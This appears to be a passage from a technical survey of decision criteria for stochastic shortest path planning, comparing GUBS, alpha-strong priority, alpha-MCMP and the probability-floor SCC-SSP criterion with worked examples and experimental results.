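This guarantee is very conservative. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, each action may lower the first value by at most 0.0005. This limit rules out a single decision that lowers the first value by 0.01, even if it saves a great deal and the total slack is five times the loss. Wray and colleagues note that a user can relax the limit in practice, but the guarantee then no longer holds.

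The method also doesn't work for S3P or MCMP. They don't discount, so γ = 1, the allowance per action is 0, and the rule is strict again. A planner could use a fixed allowance instead, but the losses would add up. On a route of 200 actions, an allowance of 0.001 per action could lower the goal probability by as much as 0.2. Later rules therefore limit how far the goal probability of the whole policy can fall.

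### A bound that does not depend on costs

GUBS, a criterion that Freire and Delgado proposed in 2017, gives each run a utility u(C) that falls as its cost C rises, plus a fixed bonus K if the run reaches the goal. The planner maximizes the average of this total. The utility range R is the difference between the highest and lowest values of u.

Because u is bounded, so is the influence of cost. Suppose one policy reaches the goal with probability P and another with a lower probability P′. The comparison most favorable to the second policy gives all its successes the highest utility, and gives its failures and every run of the first policy the lowest. Measured from that lowest utility, the second policy is then worth P′(K + R) and the first is worth PK. Freire and Delgado conclude that the less likely policy can win only if

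P′ / P > K / (K + R).

To find the bonus that protects a given ratio ρ = P′ / P, solve for K:

K = R · ρ / (1 − ρ).

In their example, the goal probabilities are 0.90 and 0.89, so ρ = 0.89 / 0.90. With R = 1, K = 0.89 / 0.01 = 89. With a bonus of 89 or more, the planner never chooses the policy with goal probability 0.89.

The policies in that example have costs of 1,000 and 1, but the calculation uses neither figure, so a user can choose K before seeing the problem. A finite penalty would have to exceed 99,900 to have the same effect, and that threshold would change with the costs.

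However, the bound limits only how much probability the planner gives up to save cost, not how much cost it accepts to gain probability. Take K = 1 and the utility function u(C) = e^(−0.1C), and suppose one policy succeeds with probability 0.9001 at a cost of 1,000 and another succeeds with probability 0.9 at a cost of 100. Both utilities are almost 0, so the first policy is worth 0.9001 and the second about 0.90004. The planner chooses the first, which adds 900 to the cost for one extra success in 10,000 runs. With e^(−0.001C) instead, it would choose the cheaper policy, so whoever sets the utility function still has to decide which costs count as large.

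### α-strong priority

Crispino turned the bound into a general test for criteria. A criterion has α-strong priority, for some α between 0 and 1, if in every problem it prefers one policy to another only when

(goal probability of the preferred policy) / (goal probability of the other) ≥ α.

S3P and MCMP satisfy this condition with α = 1 because they never prefer a policy with a lower goal probability. Discounting and finite penalties satisfy it only with α = 0, which guarantees nothing. GUBS can satisfy it for any α below 1 if K is at least R · α / (1 − α).

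*Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion*, by Crispino, Freire and Delgado, gives the example of a person at home at 11 a.m. who has to reach the airport by 11 p.m. Leaving now succeeds with probability 0.999, leaving in two hours succeeds with probability 0.998, and doing nothing always fails. Any α above 0 rules out doing nothing. With α = 0.998, the planner may choose either departure time, because the ratio of their success probabilities, 0.998 / 0.999, is about 0.998999, which is above α. Raising α to 0.999 narrowly rules out the later departure.

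Because α is a ratio of success probabilities, a value close to 1 can still allow a large increase in failures. If the safest policy fails once in a billion runs, a planner with α = 0.998 may choose one that fails twice in a thousand, which is two million times as often. This hardly matters when delivering a parcel, but if failure means a death, the user would have to set α extremely close to 1.

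### α-MCMP

In 2023 only GUBS was known to satisfy the test for every α. But its best policy depends on the cost accumulated so far, so the planner has to store many versions of each state. *α-MCMP* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2023) got the same guarantee with a small change to MCMP. Its criterion selects the policy with the lowest MCMP cost among those whose goal probability is exactly α times the maximum.

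The planner solves the same two linear programs as for MCMP, except that the second requires a flow of α · pmax into the goal instead of pmax. The resulting policy depends only on the current state, though it may have to choose actions at random.

In the delivery robot example, accepting a slightly lower goal probability avoids the absurd result. MCMP selects the helicopter because its goal probability is 0.9901, against 0.99 for the road. With α = 0.999, the required probability is about 0.9891, and the cheapest way to meet it is to take the road on 99% of trips and the field path on the rest. The average cost falls from 500 to 2.98.

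A less welcome source of savings is giving up, which the linear programs let the agent do at no cost. This is harmless when the plan must reach the goal with probability pmax. When a lower probability is accepted, the planner can reduce the expected cost by having the agent give up in cases where it could still reach the goal.

The *α-MCMP* paper includes an example of this. One action costs 101 and always reaches the goal, while another costs 100 and reaches it with probability 0.95. With α = 0.95, the planner takes the first action 95% of the time and otherwise gives up at the start, even though the first action would always reach the goal. Its average cost is 0.95 × 101 = 95.95, which is lower than the cost of always taking either action. GUBS with K = 20 and the utility function e^(−0.1C) always takes the first action.

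The definition can use the word "exactly" because a policy that succeeds more often than required can always refuse some runs until it just meets the requirement, and refusing runs never raises the average cost. So α sets the success rate itself, although a user might expect it to set a minimum that the planner would exceed when extra safety added little cost.

Crispino and his co-authors compared α-MCMP and GUBS on one problem from each of three domains. The α-MCMP policies always succeeded with probability α · pmax, and the GUBS policies always had a higher probability of success. On a river crossing with α = 0.001, the α-MCMP policy reached the other bank once in a thousand runs, while the GUBS policy with the most cost-sensitive setting reached it every time.

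### A probability floor with conditional cost

α-MCMP relaxes MCMP. In 2026 Roche and colleagues relaxed S3P in a similar way. Their safety-constrained conditional-cost SSP, or SCC-SSP, asks the user for a minimum goal probability F, the floor, and then solves

minimize (conditional cost) subject to (goal probability) ≥ F.

If F is pmax, only MaxProb policies qualify, and the criterion is the same as S3P from the starting state. If F is 1 and some policy is certain to succeed, the problem is an ordinary SSP.

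They chose conditional cost because of the failure-seeking bias. In their example, a safe policy always succeeds at a cost of 20, while a risky one succeeds with probability only 0.4, and its successes cost 25. With a penalty of 10 for failure, the risky policy has an expected cost of 19 and so looks better than the safe one.

Adding a floor to that planner doesn't remove the bias. With a floor of 0.7, it can choose between the two policies by tossing a coin. It succeeds with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, the lowest the user allows, at an expected cost of 19.5. But its successful runs now cost about 21.4 on average instead of 20. SCC-SSP chooses the safe policy at every floor, because that policy's successful runs cost 20 on average and the other's cost 25.

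A larger penalty would also make the planner choose the safe policy, but then the floor might have no effect. Roche and colleagues tested several penalties with a floor on a Triangle Tireworld problem with 1,302 states. With a penalty of 100, the planner always reached the goal, whatever the floor. With a penalty of 50, its success probability was about 0.94 even when the floor was 0.15. The success rate followed the floor only when the penalty was small.

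### Why the policy has to track its spending

S3P always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, provided all costs are positive. Below pmax this is no longer true. To see why, write the conditional cost as V / P, where P is the goal probability and V is the sum of probability times cost over the successful runs. For an agent that has already spent c, the part of V still to be decided is

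c × (probability of success from here) + (future cost, counted only on successful runs).

Under S3P, the planner may use only actions that keep the probability of success from the current state at its maximum. The first term of V is therefore the same for all of these actions, and the accumulated cost c does not affect the choice. When the planner accepts a probability below pmax, the available actions can differ in their chance of success. The larger c is, the more an increase in that chance adds to V, so the best action can change as c grows.

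Roche and colleagues prove the point with an agent that has two actions. The slow one costs 5, works one time in ten and otherwise changes nothing. The gamble costs 1, works with probability 0.6 and otherwise leads to a dead end. With a floor of 0.64, the options compare as follows:

| Policy | Goal probability | Conditional cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the slow action until it works (S3P) | 1 | 50 |
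| Gamble at once | 0.6 | 1 |
| Pick one of the two policies above at the start, the slow one 10% of the time | 0.64 | 8.66 |
| Pick an action at random at every step, the slow one about 53% of the time | 0.64 | 6.13 |
| Try the slow action once, then gamble | 0.64 | 5.84 |

The last policy is the best that meets the floor. No stationary policy can reproduce it, because the agent is in the same state before and after the slow action fails and has to remember that it has already spent 5.

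The planner has to remember only the accumulated cost, because two histories that end in the same state with the same accumulated cost have the same possible futures and the same effect on V and P. Roche and colleagues also show that, when costs are whole numbers and accumulated cost has an upper limit, the planner needs at most two deterministic policies of this kind. It picks one at random at the start and follows it throughout. With a floor of 0.62, for example, the agent would gamble at once in half of its runs and try the slow action first in the other half, for a conditional cost of 3.5.

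### Finding the policy

The algorithm first replaces each state s with pairs (s, r), where r is the cost so far, up to a budget B. A run that exceeds the budget counts as a failure. Every action costs at least 1, so r increases with each action and the agent can never return to an earlier pair. The planner can therefore work backward from the highest values of r and evaluate each pair once.

That leaves a ratio to minimize and a floor to respect. A method that Dinkelbach published in 1967 deals with the ratio. For a guess λ at the lowest conditional cost, the planner minimizes V − λP. If the minimum is 0, the guess is right. If it is negative, some policy has a conditional cost below λ, and that cost becomes the next guess. A second number, μ, deals with the floor by adding a reward for success. The full procedure is:

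1. Start with λ = B.
2. Set Λ = λ + μ. Charge each successful run its total cost minus Λ, charge each failed run 0, and find the cheapest policy by working backward.
3. If this policy succeeds less often than the floor requires, raise μ. Otherwise lower it. Repeat until two policies lie just below and just above the floor, and mix them so that the result meets it exactly.
4. Make the conditional cost of the mixture the new λ, and repeat from step 2 until λ stops changing.

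In the example with a floor of 0.62, the process ends with λ = 3.5 and μ = 75. At Λ = 78.5, gambling immediately and trying the slow action first are equally good, so the planner can mix them.

The time for each backward pass is proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the budget. The whole procedure took less than 5 seconds on the test problems. A large budget would make it much slower, and Roche and colleagues suggest heuristic search as the next step.

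### When a late success is worse than a failure

In step 2, a successful run is charged its cost minus Λ and a failed run is charged 0, so once a run is bound to cost more than Λ, the planner does better if the run fails. Roche and colleagues do not discuss this consequence.

For example, the robot at the junction can always finish, but driving into the ditch on the half of its trips that have already cost 10 lowers its conditional cost from 5.5 to 1. S3P rules this policy out, but SCC-SSP selects it if the floor is 0.5.

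Conditional cost counts only successful runs, so it removes the incentive to fail early that a planner can have when the cost of all runs counts. However, the planner can now gain from failing when success would have a high cost. In the firefighting example, a drone delayed by strong winds would raise the fleet's average arrival time, and the planner could improve that average by letting the drone crash, even though the operator would surely prefer it to arrive late.

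SCC-SSP also doesn't penalize unnecessary failures. If the safe policy in the 19-against-20 example could stay at home on 30% of days, its conditional cost would still be 20 and it would still meet a goal-probability floor of 0.7. Breaking ties in favor of the higher goal probability would fix this, but not the junction example, where there is no tie because failing lowers the conditional cost.

### Savings over S3P

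Roche and colleagues tested the criterion on 16 problems with at least 1,000 states, nine from Triangle Tireworld and seven from the river problem. On each, they ran SCC-SSP with 20 evenly spaced floors and compared its conditional cost with that of S3P, which they computed with GPCI. They also ran a constrained planner that minimizes expected cost with a penalty for failure. They tried four penalties and kept the best result at each floor.

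| Reduction in conditional cost compared with S3P | Tireworld | River |
|---|---|---|
| SCC-SSP, average over the 20 floors | 10% to 23% | 23% to 50% |
| SCC-SSP, largest at any floor | 28% to 60% | 45% to 61% |
| Constrained planner with penalty, average | 0% to 7% | 0% to 40% |

Each range runs from the problem with the smallest saving to the one with the largest. On Tireworld, savings shrank as the grid grew and as flat tires became more likely.

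These figures overstate what a user would gain by accepting a slightly higher risk. Many of the 20 floors are low, and SCC-SSP succeeds about as often as the floor requires, so the averages include policies that fail most of the time. S3P always reaches the goal on these problems, by the route with spare tires or by the bridge, so part of SCC-SSP's saving comes from reaching the goal less often.

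The lowest floor always gives the largest reduction in cost, because lowering the floor only adds policies to choose from. On the Tireworld problem with 1,302 states, S3P has a conditional cost of 47.1. With a floor of 0.02, SCC-SSP lowers this to 28.4, which is the full 40% reduction reported for that problem. Under that policy, an average of one car in 50 would arrive.

The saving available at high floors probably differs between the two domains. If the saving grew in proportion to the drop in the floor, the average saving would be about half of the largest. On most of the river problems it is three-quarters or more, which suggests that a small loss of safety brings most of the saving. On Tireworld it is closer to a third, so most of the saving there comes only at low floors. The river results agree with those of Freire, Delgado and Reis, which are better evidence for relaxing strict priority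 because they show a large saving for a very small loss of goal probability.

The comparison with the constrained planner is fairer, since both planners had to meet the same floors. At the floor of 0.02, both succeeded with that probability, but the constrained planner's successful runs cost 39.8, compared with 28.4 for the other planner's. Roche and colleagues acknowledge that they judged the constrained planner on a measure it does not optimize. The test does show that minimizing the cost of all runs works poorly for a user who wants to minimize the cost of successful ones.

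### From a floor to a goal reward

In the 2025 paper, Roche and colleagues looked for a GUBS bonus K large enough that the best policy meets the same floor without imposing it as a constraint. The planner can then use existing GUBS algorithms unchanged.

Measure utility so that a failed run is worth 0. Let L be the average utility of successful runs under the strict-priority policy, and let E be the highest such average that any policy achieves, however rarely it succeeds. A policy that misses the floor F is worth less than F(E + K), and the strict-priority policy is worth pmax(L + K). The second amount is at least as large when

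K ≥ (F · E − pmax · L) / (pmax − F).

Above this value, no policy that misses the floor can be optimal.

The earlier GUBS bound is the worst case of this formula, in which the safest policy is as expensive as possible (L = 0) and some other policy costs nothing (E = R). A floor of 0.89 and a maximum of 0.90 then give K = 89 again. Knowing more about the problem lowers the required K. With the utility function e^(−0.1C), a cheapest route that costs 1 and a safest policy that costs 1,000, K needs to be only about 80.5. If the safest policy costs 10 instead, about 47.4 is enough. As F approaches pmax, the denominator goes to 0 and K grows without limit, which restores strict priority.

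E is hard to compute because it requires optimizing over successful runs alone. Roche and colleagues replace it with the utility of the route to the goal that would be cheapest if the agent could choose the outcome of every action. An ordinary shortest-path algorithm finds this route quickly. The substitute is never lower than E, so the resulting K still guarantees the floor but may be larger than necessary.

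They tested the method on a river with 15 rows. Every policy met its floor, and most were more cautious than necessary. The agent never entered the water from row 14, one row before the bridge. Once the accumulated cost passes a certain point, the best GUBS policy follows strict priority from then on, because further costs hardly change the utility. For floors above about 0.98, the agent reached that point before it had taken the 12 steps to row 14, so by then it had to continue to the bridge.

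Roche and colleagues' 2026 tests, in which their method had a lower expected cost than i-dual, also included a chance-constrained planner, which caps the probability of failure but lets the agent give up without penalty. Their method avoided that planner's bias toward failure. This is stronger evidence for their method than the comparison with i-dual, because the chance-constrained planner could also accept some risk.

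They present the goal reward as a tractable approximation to minimizing conditional cost under a floor. It improves on the exact version in one respect, because even the highest-cost success is always valued above failure. Under GUBS, a successful run is worth K plus a utility that is never below that of a failure, so the robot at the junction would finish its trip and the delayed drone would fly on.

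### Where the floor falls

A floor is easier to explain to a user than a penalty or a bonus, but it is still a strict priority. The planner accepts any cost to reach the floor and ignores further gains in probability above it. With a floor of 0.99, SCC-SSP can send the delivery robot by road at a cost of 3. Raising the floor to 0.99005 forces it to use the helicopter on half of all trips, which raises the average cost to about 250. The implied cost of an extra success is 4.97 million, the same as under S3P. A user who sets the floor without knowing the options can't tell whether it falls just below or just above such a jump.

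The GUBS formula makes the jump less abrupt, because the floor only determines K and the planner then weighs cost against probability. But K can still be large enough that the planner behaves almost as strictly as before.

None of these limits applies to harm that the goal leaves out. The climber can stay home or attempt a climb that reaches the summit with probability 0.01 and is otherwise fatal. Under α-MCMP with α = 0.5, the climber makes the attempt half the time. SCC-SSP with a floor of 0.005 requires an attempt at least that often, and it ignores the deaths because they occur only in runs that fail. Both criteria let the climber stay home more often than S3P or MCMP, but only because they require fewer successes.
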